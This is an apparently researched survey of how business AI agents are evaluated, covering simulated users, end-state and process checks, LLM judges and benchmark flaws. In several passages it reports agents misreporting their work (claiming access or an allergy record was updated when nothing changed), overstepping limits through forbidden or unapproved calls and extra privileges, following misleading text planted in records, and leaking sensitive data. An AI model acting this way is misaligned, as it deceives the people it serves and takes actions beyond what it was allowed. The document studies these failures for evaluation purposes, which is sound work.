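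Each agent has its own memory and can use only the tools for its job. The company's systems check which agent is making each call and reject calls from agents without permission. An agent that needs something done in another department has to message a colleague there with enough context to act on. Every task involves at least two departments, and the starting instruction describes the business goal without saying who should do what.

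Of the 300 tasks, 200 involve changing records, such as opening an incident or updating an HR case. In the other 100, finance, legal and procurement agents decide whether a request complies with policy. The researchers extracted 290 rules for these decisions from GitLab's company handbook and European data-protection law. They left required information out of some requests to see whether the agents would notice.

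Yu and colleagues found that many models could do the work of a single role but did much worse on tasks that passed through several roles. That isn't surprising, since every handover is another chance to fail. The tasks that change records don't test whether an agent can ask a user for the details it needs, because the starting instruction already contains them all.

### How the simulated user works

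A simulated user makes it practical to repeat a conversation thousands of times. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected human participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four retail tasks. At that pace, the 10,140 runs that Li and colleagues did for each model would take people about 1,600 hours.

In Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4-mini simulates every user. The opening message is fixed, and the model writes up to ten replies after it. It receives a sheet of facts and the visible conversation, but not the agent's tool calls or the databases. Its instructions are to answer only what the agent asks, copy names and numbers exactly, and reply "I don't know" if it has no answer. The resulting conversations can be odd. In one retail task, a customer says she doesn't know the email address on her account, then gives her order number when the agent asks for that instead.

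Simulated users can also invent facts. Li and colleagues had two other language models check 19,390 replies for claims that the facts or the conversation didn't support, and the models flagged 6.3% of them. Two people reviewed 60 flagged replies and 60 cleared ones. They agreed with every clearance but only about half of the flags, so the true error rate may be nearer 3%, plus any errors the models missed.

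The rate of flagged replies varied widely by agent, from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2. Using the same simulated user for every agent therefore doesn't guarantee equally accurate replies. Presumably some agents ask more questions that the fact sheet doesn't answer.

The audit also suggests that many of the conversations are very short. In 39% of the 15,000 sampled, the simulated user wrote nothing after the opening message.

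Giving the simulated user tools seems to reduce its mistakes, because the state of the simulated phone limits what the user can plausibly report. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 16% for their telecom user, with 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% for the retail user from τ-bench. Thinkingbox's users have no tools, so they can't carry out any advice. In the Wi-Fi task, Daniel says he will try the suggested steps later and the agent puts the ticket on hold, so the test can't show whether those steps would have fixed his connection.

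A more serious objection is that Thinkingbox's users are always cooperative and never change their aim. A real employee might misremember their current access, insist that a manager has already approved the upgrade, or ask for a second application halfway through. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a constant, cooperative user makes it easier to compare agents. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a company deploying the agent also needs to know how it handles difficult people. Most tests don't cover this. Nine of the 11 earlier benchmarks that *τ-Emotion-Bench* lists have no users who behave emotionally.

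### Simulated users compared with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, up to 77.8% of the time.

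People were curter and less polite than simulated users. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Polite messages made up 15.3% and 49.0%, respectively. Simulated users also tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

Better models weren't reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues also instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

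Participants' judgments of whether the agent had succeeded often differed from the benchmark's results. They considered 70.6% of the failed runs successful, and a third of the passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. This doesn't show that the benchmark was wrong, because a customer can't see whether the agent updated the company's records correctly.

Seshadri and colleagues tested an older agent, running on GPT-4o, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. Two companies could therefore report quite different scores for the same agent if they chose different simulated users.

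For the comparison with people, the researchers picked 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from zero to five successes in five simulated runs. This selection fixed the simulated average at 50%, and the agent averaged 45.2% with American participants. The averages were close only because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never solved in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks it had solved in three of five runs.

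Chance could explain part of the first difference, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second difference, though there were only three tasks at each level.

Testing with simulated users also hid a difference in success rates between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points. A single simulated customer gives one success rate for everybody, so a company relying on it wouldn't know that its agent served some customers much worse than others.

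Both studies may exaggerate how much harder real customers are to serve than simulated ones, because the participants were acting out assigned tasks. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of the people's mistakes may have come from misreading their instructions, which real customers wouldn't have. But real customers also forget details and misunderstand questions, and an agent has to cope with that.

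Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every business area and a range of difficulty. Testers should then report whether the agents still rank in the same order.

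## Checking the final state of the business records

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* uses an example to explain why Thinkingbox grades a run mainly by the records it leaves behind. A hotel guest asks a support agent for a room away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent takes the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request. But the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

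An end-state check tests whether the final business records match those the task required, with none missing or extra. An agent can look things up in any order, ask unnecessary questions or recover from an error and still pass, as long as the records end up correct.

### From starting records to a verdict

In Thinkingbox, the check works like this:

1. The harness loads the task's starting records into a fresh copy of the company's systems.
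2. The agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit. It can change the records only through the task's tools.
3. The harness collects the lasting changes from each system, using a function that the agent can't see or call.
4. The harness compares the final records with a reference copy, which shows how they should look after a correct run.
5. The run passes only if every condition holds.

Li and colleagues write the third step as

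e = Δ(s₀, s_T, ρ)

where s₀ is the state of the test world at the start, s_T is its state when the run ends, and ρ (rho) is the trace. Δ is the procedure that extracts the lasting changes for this task, and e is the resulting list of changes. They write the verdict as

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m = ∏ c_i(s_T, e, ρ)

Each c represents one of the task's m conditions and equals 1 if that condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The formula multiplies these values, so V is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula includes the trace because a few conditions concern the agent's final message.

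Thinkingbox compares the records quickly by computing a hash of each database. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data changes. If the hash matches the reference copy's, the records match. If it doesn't, the software lists the fields that differ, so the tester can see what went wrong.

Two correct runs can differ in ways that don't matter, such as the reference number automatically assigned to a new ticket. Yu and colleagues, who built the simulated company with 11 agents, discard fields without business meaning before comparing the records from before and after a run.

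The extraction also has to cover changes that the agent caused indirectly. In large business systems, one update can trigger automatic workflows that change other records. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests agents in such a system. In one setting, the agent sees only the tool's reply, which may confirm only that its own update succeeded. In the other, it also sees a log of what changed. A grader that reads the records directly doesn't depend on the reply.

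### Four endings for the access request

Daniel Wright, the bank employee who wants more access to the Admin Panel, should end up with write access to non-personal data in place of his read-only access, and a ticket should record the change. The grading below illustrates the published method. It uses three separate conditions to show the arithmetic, whereas Thinkingbox compares all the records at once.

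| Ending | Lasting changes (e) | Daniel's access is right | Ticket is right | Nothing else changed | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Old access removed, new access granted, ticket added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent says it is done, but nothing changed | None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent upgraded the wrong employee | Another employee's access changed, ticket added for Daniel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
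| The agent made the right change and granted an extra privilege | The three correct changes, plus access to a second application | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every case the agent could tell Daniel that his access has been upgraded, and in three of the four a ticket would contain the same claim. A tester has to check the access records to identify the correct run.

The verdict is the same for all three failures, but they wouldn't matter equally to a company. If Daniel still can't edit anything, he will notice and ask again, whereas the extra privilege may go unnoticed until an intruder takes over his account and uses it. To tell these failures apart, a company has to check which conditions failed as well as V.

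Li and colleagues describe a real run that ended the second way. The agent correctly worked out which access Daniel should have, but it tried to grant the new level without removing the old one, so the tool returned an error. The agent then told Daniel that it had "updated your access accordingly". Afterwards the login system held 12 access records instead of the expected 13, and the support system held five tickets instead of six. (The expected total is 13 presumably because the old access stays on file, marked as removed.)

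### Runs that looked finished

Many failed runs look complete. Li and colleagues took 121,680 recorded runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed, and counted how many of the failures would have passed each of three deliberately weak tests. The second and third tests each added a requirement to the one before.

| What the weak grader requires | Share of failed runs it would pass |
|---|---|
| A final message that declares the job done and asks no question | 84.9% |
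| Also, at least one call to a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| Also, no explicit error in the last tool result | 67.2% |

These are shares of the failed runs, so they don't directly show how often a run that looks complete has succeeded. The strictest of the three tests would have passed 53,697 failed runs, and only 41,827 runs succeeded. Even if that test had also passed every successful run, at most 44% of the runs it passed would have been successes. That share would be higher for better models, since these 12 succeeded in only about a third of their runs.

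Comparing the records also shows what the agents got wrong. Of the failed runs, 77.6% had a wrong value in at least one field, 43.3% left something extra, and 25.4% lacked something the task required. A run can fall into more than one group. Agents left unwanted changes more often than they omitted required ones, so a grader that checks only for the required changes misses a common kind of mistake.

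Successful tool calls don't guarantee a correct result either. In one insurance task, a customer asks for more time to make an overdue payment. The agent confirms her identity and finds that she has already had two such arrangements in 12 months, the maximum for her type of account. It then grants a third. Every change goes through without an error and the ticket is marked as solved, but the agent should have refused the request.

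More often, the agent ran into a visible problem and didn't recover from it. On average, this happened in 79.9% of a model's failures, and the problem was a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup. Li and colleagues assigned each run to the first category that fitted, and this category came first, so the figure includes some runs that also had other faults.

A grader that reads the content of the final message does better than one that only checks whether the agent stopped. Banerjee and colleagues had a language model judge the replies on 402 of their customer-management tasks. Across 16 systems, 650 runs (about 10% of all runs on those tasks) passed the reply check but failed the task. In Li and colleagues' analysis, 44% of runs failed while passing all three weak tests. The models and tasks also differ, so the better grader explains only part of the gap.

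In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. A fairly careful grader would have missed the error, because the agent's reply was acceptable and it had called the right tools in the right order. The error showed in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines which mistakes matter most in τ-bench, separating steps that change records from those that don't. Each additional departure from the correct changes reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. This is partly a result of how τ-bench scores tasks, since it compares the final database with the expected one. But it suggests that an agent's builder should put most of the safeguards around the few steps that change records.

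### Comparing everything or checking selected facts

Thinkingbox compares all the records with a reference copy, so it can catch changes that nobody anticipated, but this works only for tasks with a single correct final state. Other benchmarks check selected facts, so they can accept several good results but are more likely to miss a side effect, meaning a lasting change that the task didn't call for.

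In *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, Malay, Nayak and colleagues take the second approach. Their benchmark has 1,150 tasks in eight areas of business, with 512 tools and 164 database tables. For each task, experts wrote hidden scripts that query the database after the run, and the agent passes only if every query returns the required answer. For Daniel's request, the scripts might check whether he now has the right level of access and whether a ticket exists, without specifying the ticket's wording. But if the expert forgot to include a check of his access to other applications, the scripts could miss an extra privilege.

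AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark built around everyday apps, shows that a test can check selected facts and still look for side effects. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld's 750 tasks, in which agents write code to operate simulated versions of nine services, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo. For each task, people wrote several assertions, which are statements that must be true of the final database. Some of these check for unintended changes. If the task is to pay a friend, for example, the assertions could require one payment of the right amount and no other change to the user's account, but let the agent choose the accompanying message.

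Banerjee and colleagues, whose task contracts can list protected records, score compliance with such prohibitions separately from the work the agent has to do. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the 16 systems obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of runs but met the full set of conditions in only 66.8%. An agent that did nothing would leave every protected record intact, so a high score for avoiding harm isn't evidence of useful work.

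These benchmarks all use simplified versions of business software. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a little closer to real products. Its 224 tasks use the interfaces of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar but run in a sandbox.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) installed isolated copies of three real, widely used software products: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development and ERPNext for managing a company's resources. For the first two, they took tasks from older benchmarks and replaced the graders, which had relied on fixed expected values or scripts that inspected a web page. The new graders query the running product about its records after the agent has finished.

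One ServiceNow task requires an agent to order an iPad Pro. An agent without an ordering tool opened a support ticket instead. It failed the task because it never placed the order, although a lenient reader might accept the ticket as a reasonable substitute.

Using the real product removes one source of error, since the tester doesn't have to imitate how the software behaves. But it also makes each task slower to set up and reset, and an update to the product could break the grader. Testing on an isolated copy still doesn't show how the agent would handle a particular company's data and settings.

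### Decisions and messages

Some business processes end in a decision that changes no other record. In the approval tasks from Yu and colleagues, the business databases are the same before and after, so the grader compares the agent's decision with a reference decision. The agent has to choose the right label, such as approve, reject or ask for more documents. It also has to cite the rules behind its choice and identify any required information that is missing, which makes a lucky guess much less likely to pass.

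A program calculates the reference decision from the company's rules, so the same case always gets the same answer. But a language model extracted those rules from policy documents. Yu and colleagues required a word-for-word quote from the source for each rule, which guards against invented rules but doesn't rule out a misreading of a real one.

Sometimes the agent's message is part of the task. In the hotel example, the agent must add the request to the booking and also warn the guest that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room. Thinkingbox uses a program to compare the records and a language model to check only whether the message says that the preference is subject to availability. Other tasks test whether the agent withheld a confidential detail about a hotel.

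Only 30 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks (about 6%) have such a question, whereas Banerjee and colleagues check the reply in 72% of their tasks. In the other 477 Thinkingbox tasks, an agent could make the right change, tell the customer something false about it and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this to keep the language model's judgment out of most verdicts. This choice makes scores easier to reproduce, but a company that deploys a customer-facing agent would need to check the messages separately.

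Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping. If a task changes records, a program compares their final state with the correct one. If it involves giving information or following a procedure, a language model judges whether the agent did what it should have. How easy the agent was to deal with is scored separately from 1 to 5, so it can't make up for a failed task.

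### How the check can go wrong

An end-state check can be no more accurate than its reference answer. Thinkingbox leaves out tasks with several defensible results, but a company testing its own agent can't always do that, because its agent has to handle whatever requests come in.

Even when a task has a single correct answer, people can disagree about it. In one retail task, a customer asks for an update on a support ticket about a missing parcel. The agent finds the ticket, explains its status and offers to look into the shipment, and the customer says that this solves the problem. But the run fails because the shop's policy requires such tickets to be put on hold during the carrier's investigation, and the agent left this one open. The verdict is right under the policy, though the customer got what she asked for. The score alone doesn't show how many failures were of this kind and how many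 involved sending money to the wrong account.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench offers a cleaned set of airline tasks that keeps 26 of the original 50. Some of the removed tasks had the wrong passenger details in the answer key. In others, the key required the agent to cancel a flight that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. Some tasks also referred to dates already in the past, which made the requested action impossible.

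Other actions leave no trace in the final records. An agent could reveal a colleague's salary in conversation without changing any record, or give Daniel administrator rights and remove them before the run ends. To catch such actions, a tester has to check the agent's steps as well as the result. Banerjee and colleagues do this by failing any run that attempts a forbidden action.

Sometimes the correct final state is the same as the starting state. If a customer asks to change a ticket and the airline doesn't allow changes to it, the agent should refuse and leave the booking alone. An agent that crashed would also leave the booking unchanged, so a check of the booking alone would pass both agents.

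### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

This last problem distorted a well-known benchmark. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of questions for finding faults in them. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks, including τ-bench and Cybench.

The checklist separates two reasons a score can be misleading. The task may be faulty, so that an agent can succeed without the skill under test or fail despite having it. Or the grader may be faulty, so that its result doesn't match what the agent achieved. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faulty tasks, seven had faulty graders, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported their results.

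The checklist has three rules for graders that compare final states. The reference should include every state that a successful agent could reach. The comparison should cover both what should change and what should stay the same. The required state should be complicated enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it.

τ-bench broke the third rule. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer asks for something impossible and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returned nothing at all therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o, which actually tried to help the customers, scored 35%. In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader looked for certain text in the agent's reply, so an agent could pass by pasting in the whole database.

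Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%. That figure is right for an agent that does nothing, but subtracting 38 points from every published score would be wrong. A real agent that checks the rules and refuses an impossible request has done its job. τ-bench's score was flawed because it couldn't distinguish such a refusal from a failure to do anything. Refusing correctly is also hard for agents that try to be useful. Malay and colleagues included impossible requests in their benchmark, and the best of the 14 models they tested handled only 53.9% of them correctly.

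Zhu and colleagues also found two grading faults in CVE-Bench, a benchmark that several of them had built. In it, agents attack copies of real web applications with known weaknesses. One grader searched the database log for a sign of a certain attack, but the sign could appear even if the attack had failed. Another was supposed to check that the agent had made the web application contact a forbidden server, but it counted any contact as a success, and some agents had contacted the server directly. Both graders accepted a sign that usually accompanies success without checking that the attack had succeeded.

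A grader can also mark correct work as wrong. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer, websites had changed since the benchmark's release, so the graders no longer found what they were programmed to look for. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks that used the Chrome browser and lowered a leading agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

Developers have since corrected many of these faults:

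- **CVE-Bench.** Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, report that the agent now has to extract specific data to pass the tasks that had relied on the log. This affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points. The forbidden server now accepts traffic only from the web application, which affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%. The new version also fixes two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success.
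- **τ-bench.** The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* project has released a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%. Separately, Barres and colleagues list more than 75 corrections to tasks in τ³-bench. They removed wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions and fixed requirements that no agent could have met. They based the work on the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues.
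- **OSWorld.** The checklist project has also patched the 13 broken browser tasks.

Simple trial runs before release would have exposed most of these faults. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves each task correctly, to confirm that the grader accepts a good run. They also recommend investigating any surprising result, such as a weak agent that keeps passing a hard task. They found the problem with the forbidden server this way. Li and colleagues' reviewers run the opposite test on every task in Thinkingbox, confirming that the check rejects an agent that does nothing.

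## Checking whether the required steps were followed

Two agents can leave identical records even though only one did the job properly. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who reports an unauthorised transaction to a bank that wants such reports confirmed in writing. Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, requires the bank to tell her this when she makes the report and to give her the address to write to. Both agents file the dispute correctly, but only one tells her that the bank wants written confirmation.

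Both runs pass an end-state check because their dispute records are the same, but the second customer may never send the letter that the bank is waiting for. To tell the runs apart, a tester has to do a process check, which means reading the trace to see whether the agent followed the required steps, in the required order and with the required permissions. A run that passes the end-state check but fails the process check is a false pass, much like a correct flag obtained without the intended attack.

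### Turning a regulation into a check

CXBench has 120 customer-service tasks, 20 in each of six regulated fields: banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The researchers wrote 53 rule cards based on the regulations. Each card lists a provision, when it applies, what the agent must do, and the evidence a grader should find in the trace.

A card has to settle details that the regulation leaves open. Regulation E requires the notice when the customer reports the error, but a grader needs an exact deadline for it. The card sets the deadline at the point when the agent asks the customer to confirm a draft of the dispute, which seems reasonable but is the benchmark's choice rather than a legal requirement.

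Code checks the rules about order and permissions, and whether the dispute that the customer confirmed matches the one filed. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the rules that depend on wording, such as a ban on promising an outcome that nobody can guarantee. It works through a checklist for the task and cites evidence from the trace for each finding. One failed item, however minor, fails the run. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the verdicts combine like this:

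process = rules × judge

false pass = outcome × (1 − process)

In one insurance task, the agent drafted a request for a total-loss review, corrected it, and got the customer's confirmation. The system then submitted the right request, so the outcome score was 1. But the agent had never checked whether the person reporting the loss was authorized to do so, and it hadn't properly carried the required notices over to the corrected draft. The run failed both the code check and the judge's review.

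### Four in five successes were false passes

Yu, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models once on every task, for a total of 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 runs (69.29%), but only 116 (13.81%) passed both checks. The other 466 runs with the right outcome were false passes. They made up 55.48% of all runs and 80.07% of the runs that an outcome-only test would have counted as successes.

The gap was widest in banking, where 94.29% of runs reached the right outcome but only 5.71% passed both checks. The process check also separated models with equal outcome scores. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both got 77.5% of outcomes right, but they passed both checks on 21.7% and 13.3% of tasks, respectively. Each model ran each task only once, so many such differences could be due to chance, and only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models were statistically significant. None of the seven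 models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

Of the 466 false passes, 329 count as false only because the LLM judge rejected them. The code checks alone rejected another 38, and both graders rejected the remaining 99. With only the code checks, there would have been 137 false passes, or 24% of the correct outcomes instead of 80%.

The judge's accuracy therefore matters a great deal. An expert graded 120 traces from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and agreed with the judge on 106 of them (88.33%). The expert upheld 83 of the judge's 87 failures but also failed 10 of the 33 runs that the judge had passed. In this sample the judge was slightly too lenient, so its mistakes don't explain the high rate of false passes. But the evidence is thin because it comes from a single expert, in software engineering rather than law. The team also used the same traces to refine the judge, so it may well be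 less accurate on new ones.

The researchers also regraded 720 runs with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. Its process verdicts matched the original ones in 92.22% of cases, and the share of runs passing both checks rose only slightly, from 13.89% to 14.72%. But GLM-5.1's share rose from 21.67% to 28.33%, so the choice of judge can affect an individual model's results.

A more likely explanation for the high rate is that the standard is strict. A run can fail on any item in its checklist, and some of the rules aren't law. One insurance rule, which agents broke in 47 of the false passes, requires the agent to read a summary of the policy before it checks the reporter's authority. That order comes from an institution's own workflow, and the regulations that the card cites don't prescribe it. A false pass therefore means that a run failed a requirement as the benchmark encodes it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues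 warn that it is not a legal finding.

### Who presses the button

In CXBench's default mode, the agent can't submit anything. It prepares a draft, the customer confirms the details, and the software submits the draft if the details match. In a second mode, the agent has the submission tools and is responsible for getting the confirmation itself.

GPT-5.4 passed both checks on 25 of the 120 tasks in the default mode, but on only one when it could submit directly. This drop isn't strong evidence for keeping the last step out of the agent's hands, because the grader still enforced a rule against direct submission in a mode that gave the agent the tools for it. Removing this rule raised the score from 1 to 9, and removing every check related to submission raised it to 22, which is statistically indistinguishable from 25.

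In the last comparison, GPT-5.4 handled the other requirements about equally well in both modes. But the removed checks included whether the customer had confirmed what the agent submitted, and the score of 9 suggests that the agent often got this wrong when the software didn't enforce confirmation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the control is useless.

### Rules that must hold throughout a long task

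*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests much longer work without an LLM judge. Its 50 tasks come from the procedures of a payments company, and the reference solutions average about 112 tool calls. The agent has to find the rules that apply among 789 documents, some of which are out of date. Code then checks whether the agent met the customer's goal, followed the process rules and left protected records alone. A run succeeds only if it passes all three checks.

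In one task, a customer has $60 in an account and must keep at least $20 there throughout. The agent pays a $60 retainer, which leaves nothing. A refund of $18.66 and an adjustment of $50 then arrive, the agent makes a final payment of $40, and the account ends with $28.66. The final balance is above the minimum and the right people have their money, so only the account's history shows that the agent broke the rule when it paid the retainer.

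In another task, the agent tried to make a payment before the customer had approved it. The system blocked the payment. The customer then approved it, and the agent completed the task. Zhao, Tong and colleagues count this as a process failure because the agent acted without permission, although the company's controls arguably worked as they should.

That choice affects the scores. Qwen3.8-27B met the goal but broke a rule in 14 runs, eight of which included a refused attempt of this kind. If those eight runs broke no other rule, ignoring refused attempts would raise its success rate from 32.7% to 38.0%.

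| Model | Runs | Met the goal | Passed every check | Met the goal but broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 150 | 97 | 92 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 150 | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 150 | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 150 | 63 | 49 | 14 |

Across all ten models in BizAgentBench, about 9% of the runs that met the goal broke a rule, compared with 80% in CXBench. The two benchmarks use different models and tasks, and they also define violations differently. BizAgentBench mainly checks for concrete events such as an unapproved payment or a low balance, whereas CXBench also grades what the agent told the customer.

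Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used GPT-5 to look for procedural faults in successful τ-bench runs by three models, and found them in 27% to 78% of those runs. The faults include ignoring a customer's stated preference and leaving a direct question unanswered, which a company might tolerate. A false-pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules were checked.

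### Harm from ordinary requests

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a normal-sounding request can't or shouldn't be carried out as asked. Era is a commercial product that simulates a company and its software, including Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack. The agent can attempt any change that the real products would allow. A gateway records and blocks each attempt, usually with a message that nothing has changed.

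In one task, the user asks the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that the record is up to date. The gateway refuses the correction. In 10 of 57 runs, the agent still told the clinic that it had updated the record. The record is the same in these runs as in honest ones, so a database check could not distinguish them, but a clinic that believes the message could rely on a record with a dangerous error.

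The researchers ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation:

| Main violation | Runs |
|---|---|
| False claim about an action or a record | 290 |
| Followed misleading text planted in the company's records | 266 |
| Sent sensitive data to the wrong audience | 249 |
| Made a promise that no record supported | 93 |
| Acted against a stated policy | 13 |
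| Refused a proper request | 7 |

The four best models had violations in 22% to 24% of their runs, and the worst, Kimi K3, had them in 55%. Every task contains something that might lead the agent to commit a violation, so these rates aren't estimates of how often agents misbehave at work.

An agent could avoid most violations by doing nothing, so some tasks have a "safe twin", which looks the same but contains a request the agent should fulfil. The researchers also report whether the agent did the task correctly in each run. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates but did the task correctly in only 30 of 122 runs. GPT-6 Astra had a similar violation rate and did the task correctly in 88 of 123.

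The grading used no language model. Code flagged suspicious runs and a person read each one, so any violation that the code missed went uncounted. Human graders still need rules for awkward cases, such as when an agent sends a correction and a message saying "done" in the same turn, before it can learn that the system refused the correction. Sadon and colleagues decided that this isn't a false claim, but that saying "done" without trying to make the correction is. After seeing a first version of the results, they made rulings that reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised the violation rate for Claude Opus 5.5 from 17% to 22%.

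### Checking the agent's actions

The task contracts in CRM-Agent-Bench, the Salesforce benchmark, can specify the order of an agent's actions, the details of each required call, and how many times the agent must make it. The agent may make other calls between the required ones unless the contract forbids them. A required call counts only if it succeeds, but a forbidden call is a violation even if the system rejects it.

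Banerjee and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.5 twice tried to cancel an appointment belonging to another customer. The system refused both times and the agent's final reply was acceptable, so the run failed only the check on forbidden calls. The attempts might have succeeded at a company with looser permissions, which is a good reason to count them.

Other action checks are easier to dispute. In one task, the contract required the agent to search for products that were incompatible with each other, but the agent searched for compatible ones. The judge accepted its reply, but the run still failed. If the agent's search was enough to answer the customer's question, the contract ruled out a valid method.

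In the 650 runs where the reply was acceptable but the task failed, 508 lacked a required call or a required repetition of one, 399 had wrong details in a call, and 141 had calls in the wrong order. A run can have several of these faults. Only 180 of the 555 tasks check the final records for expected changes, so the 44 runs that failed such a check may not be the only ones with wrong records.

### The accuracy of LLM judges

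Published tests of LLM judges give very different results. *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with two human annotators on 207 possible breaches of four policies. The judge reported a violation in 77% of cases and the humans in 20%. The judge missed four violations, and only 38 of its 159 reports were right, so a company that relied on it would mostly investigate agents that had done nothing wrong.

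The judge in *ClawTrack* (2026), by contrast, agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.851, compared with 0.874 among the experts. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge that had notes on what a correct run should achieve. The judge in CRM-Agent-Bench sees only the instruction, the criteria and the agent's messages. It matched the human verdict in 92 of the 96 cases on which two raters agreed, and was too strict in the other four.

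These three judges used criteria written for the particular task, which probably helped. In some cases the question was also easier, because it is much simpler to check whether a reply mentions a certain fact than whether a long series of actions followed a general policy.

A high percentage of agreement can also be misleading. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a fixed check of whether the trace supported an agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, which sounds respectable. But the judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the fixed check accepted 20.9%. Two graders handing out verdicts at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time:

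0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 ≈ 0.754

Kappa corrects for this and comes to only 0.09.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce an unreliable ranking. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that misjudging 10% to 15% of runs can substantially change the agents' ranking. The CXBench judge disagreed with its expert on about 12% of traces, which is another reason to distrust small differences between the models CXBench tested.

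A tester can limit the effect of the judge's errors by giving it less to decide. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether security agents stay within their permitted targets, uses code to identify the violations that code can prove. The judge examines only the remaining runs and can't overturn the code's findings. If it reports a violation, it has to cite the tool call and the part of the scope statement that the call breached, so a person can check the claim quickly.

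### When the route matters

The best argument for grading only the outcome is that good agents find routes the tester didn't think of. For this reason, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a rule that required a set sequence of calls. The rule caught all 50 runs in which the researchers had planted a wrong tool call and raised no false alarms on the clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the main checker had passed.

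Checking the records also avoids the errors of an LLM judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines the faults that judges miss in transaction agents, acknowledges this advantage. But it points out that comparing database states can't show where an agent's behaviour went wrong, which someone trying to fix the agent needs to know.

Grading only the outcome is easiest to justify when the result contains nearly everything the organisation cares about and mistakes along the way do no harm. Examples include cleaning up duplicate customer records on a test copy and writing code that has good tests. In these tasks, nobody is worse off if the agent opens the wrong file first, and a rule about the order of its searches would mostly penalise harmless differences in approach.

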